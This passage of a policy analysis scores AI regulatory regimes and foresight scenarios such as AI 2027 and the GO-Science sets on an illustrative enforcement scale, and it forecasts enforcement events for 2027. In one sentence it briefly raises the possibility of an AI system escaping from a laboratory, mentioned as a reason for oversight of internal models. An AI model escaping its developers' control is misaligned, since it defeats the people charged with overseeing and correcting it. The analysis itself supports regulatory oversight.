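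RAND has also tested how officials might respond to a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants in discussing an acute threat to US security or the economy. This is a sensible way to rehearse White House decisions. A similar exercise for the EU would need someone to play the AI Office, which would have to cite an article of the AI Act for any demand it made.

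### A scale for comparing them

The following scale is an illustration made for this comparison, and no government uses it.

- **0:** no power over the developer
- **1:** disclosure, meaning that the developer must publish or hand over information
- **2:** disclosure with penalties
- **3:** compelled access to the model and corrective orders
- **4:** permission in advance

The two scores on paper show the highest level the law allowed on 4 December 2026, first for models on the market and then for models a developer uses only internally. The score in use is the highest level officials have reached with a frontier developer. A 2 in use requires that they have started a case for a penalty, and a 3 requires that they have demanded access to a model or ordered a change.

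| Regime | On paper, released models | On paper, internal models | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 3 | Disputed, from 0 to 3 | 1 |
| California | 2 | 2 | 1 under SB 53; 2 with older laws |
| New York | 0; 2 from 1 January 2027 | 0; 2 from 1 January 2027 | 0 |
| Illinois | 0; 2 from 1 January 2027 | 0; 2 once the duties on internal models apply | 0 |
| US federal (FTC) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 0 | 4 |

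Several of these scores are debatable. The EU could get a 2 for use, since the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic carry the threat of a fine. It gets a 1 because the Commission had not opened proceedings by 4 December, and a company learns more about a regulator from a case than from a warning in a letter.

California scores a 2 in use only if you count its lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on older laws. The lawsuit should count when judging whether California acts against AI companies, but not when judging SB 53. On paper, California scores a 2 for large developers and a 1 for smaller ones, which face no penalties under SB 53.

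China is the only regime that scores higher in use than on paper. The written rules let officials suspend a service but do not mention a licence, while in practice the filing works as one. But the score of 4 is a poor guide to severe risks, because the official tests mainly cover content.

The FTC was the hardest to score. It can demand documents but usually cannot fine a first offence, which suggests a score of 1. It can also order a company to change its conduct, which would count toward a 3, but it must first show that the conduct was deceptive or unfair. It has no specific power to test a model.

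The federal score covers only the FTC. Pre-release testing at the federal level is voluntary. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that developers already work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, to evaluate models before release. Officials may learn more about a model from these evaluations than from many compulsory reports, but the evaluations score 0 because a company can stop taking part. Under the contested reading of the Defense Production Act, the President could decide who gets enough computing power to train a frontier model, which would score 4. The federal government could therefore be near the bottom or at the top of the scale, depending on whether that reading is correct, and the courts may never have to decide that.

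The scores show that how strong a regime is depends on the scenario. On paper, the EU has stronger powers than California over a chatbot on the market. California may have the stronger law for a model that a company never releases, which matters if the worry is an AI system escaping from a laboratory, because the state requires developers to send summaries of the risks and can penalise them for not doing so.

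The word also covers both fines and orders to stop. California can seek penalties under SB 53 but cannot use the law to stop a model. China can stop a service but can impose only small fines for security failures. The scale has the same weakness, since a score of 2 would look the same in New York as in a country with fines of 10% of turnover.

### Where the scenarios fall

| Scenario | Who controls developers, and how | Place on the scale |
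|---|---|---|
| GO-Science's set of 2023 | No British policy; regulation appears as cooperation between countries | No value |
| Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy (GO-Science, 2026) | The US government, through unspecified "policy levers" | Anywhere from 0 to 4 |
| Take-Off (GO-Science, 2026) | A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls access | 4 |
| *AI 2027*, up to September 2027 | The White House, through a contract and direct orders | 3 in Washington; 0 in London and Brussels for internal models |
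| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The US government merges projects and centralises computing power | Beyond 4 |
| "The Corked Bottle" (RAND) | Several actors halt development | 4, with permission refused to everyone |
| "The New '90s" and "Cold War 2" (RAND) | The descriptions concern who develops AGI | No value |
| The OECD's four scenarios | The summary describes the pace of progress | No value |

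The scale ends at 4 because a government that owns a developer no longer has to enforce rules against it from outside. In Take-Off, China has fully nationalised its AI sector, so it too is beyond the scale. In reality, Chinese companies still have to apply to a regulator and wait for its decision.

Most of these scenarios depict either no enforcement or a government in full command. The actual laws mostly fall in between, letting officials request information, seek penalties and, in Europe, test and restrict a model. Scenario writers have some reason to prefer the extremes, because nationalising a laboratory changes the plot and requesting information usually doesn't. But the scenarios give officials little help in deciding how to use the powers they will mostly be working with in 2027.

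The White House scores 3 in *AI 2027*, two levels above the FTC's real score. Kokotajlo and colleagues may still be right about what a president could get a company to do in an emergency. They rely on the president's influence and the company's wish to keep his support, which a comparison of statutes does not cover.

### When a simple value is good enough

The usual defence of simple values is that scenarios explore possibilities rather than make predictions. *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues for testing policies against a range of futures to find those that would hold up in all of them. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, similarly concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of developments in AI. For this purpose, the differences between the scenarios matter more than whether each one gets the law right.

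Scenarios are also limited in how much detail they can include, because each uncertainty with two outcomes doubles the number of combinations. GO-Science's first set had five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. Its researchers removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted to choose the final five. The researchers called the two-outcome version an "unrealistically binary simplification" but needed it to get a manageable number. The 2026 set has six uncertainties, which would give 64 combinations by the same method. Adding one for enforcement would make 128, and adding separate ones for inspection, fines and stop orders instead would make 512.

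The defence works well for leaving out British policy, because a scenario that already included a powerful British regulator could not help a civil servant find out whether Britain needed one.

Avoiding assumptions about British policy is a weaker reason for leaving out other countries' laws. British officials cannot change the AI Act or SB 53, so for Britain these laws are external conditions, like the supply of chips. GO-Science describes chip supply and American ownership in some detail, and could describe foreign regulators in the same way.

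*AI 2027* is presented as an attempt to forecast, so readers can fairly compare its account of government power with the law, as long as they allow for laws passed after April 2025. The scenario was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next. It describes its team's forecasting record as excellent but acknowledges that much of the scenario is guesswork.

A simple value such as "weak regulation" also fails when a scenario's conclusion depends on details it leaves out. It may be enough for a scenario about jobs, but in one about a dangerous model inside a company, the reader needs to know whether any official can find out about the model and whether anyone can stop it. A sentence such as "the regulator can withdraw a product but cannot inspect internal models" would cover both points without adding a variable.

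GO-Science's first set of scenarios suggests another solution. It includes "wildcards", unlikely events that policymakers can use to test their plans, such as a leak of a leading company's models. An enforcement wildcard could have the Commission take a widely used model off the European market within ten working days. A hospital or bank that depends on the model would quickly find out whether it had a replacement, and GO-Science would not have to rewrite the scenarios.

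### What would change the scores

| Date | Observation | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 or January 2027 | The Commission opens formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic | EU in use: from 1 to 2 |
| 1 January 2027 | The laws in New York and Illinois take effect | On paper: from 0 to 2 for released models |
| By 30 April 2027 | Developers send New York their first quarterly summaries on internal models, unless they agree another schedule | New York in use: at least 1 |
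| From 3 January 2027 | The new Congress passes a power to suspend development, or a ban on release without government tests | US federal on paper: to 3 or 4 |
| No fixed date | California sues a developer under SB 53 | SB 53 in use: from 1 to 2 |
| No fixed date | The Commission demands access to a model | EU in use: to 3, even without a fine |
| No fixed date | EU judges rule that the research exemption covers models a company never releases | EU on paper, internal models: 0 |
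| No fixed date | Congress overrides the state frontier laws | The three states on paper: to 0 |

Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, would not change its score because the auditor works for the developer and cannot give it orders. The audits could still help the Attorney General build a case, a benefit the scale does not capture.

The same events make good questions for forecasters, but the wording has to be exact. The answer to "Will California sue a frontier developer over AI safety in 2026?" was yes on 16 November, but if the question had specified a suit under SB 53, the answer would still have been no on 4 December. A question about an EU "investigation" of OpenAI would be just as unclear, because newspapers used that word in October for a request for information. A question about "formal proceedings" would be much less ambiguous.

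The procedure makes a first fine under the AI Act's rules on models close to impossible before the end of 2026. Even if the Commission had opened a case and sent its preliminary findings on 4 December, the provider would have had until at least 25 December to reply.

Italy's case against OpenAI and the Commission's case against X give a rough guide to how quickly a fine could come in 2027. The Italian regulator fined OpenAI about nine months after opening penalty proceedings. At that pace, proceedings opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine in October, but at the pace of the X case there would be no fine that year.

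If there is an 80% chance that proceedings open by the end of January, and a 20% chance that a case opened by then leads to a fine within the year, the chance of a fine by this route in 2027 is 80% × 20%, or 16%. Both inputs are assumptions, and two earlier cases are very little evidence for the second. The estimate should rise if the Commission sends preliminary findings by the summer, and fall if it starts to negotiate binding commitments, which could end a case without a fine.
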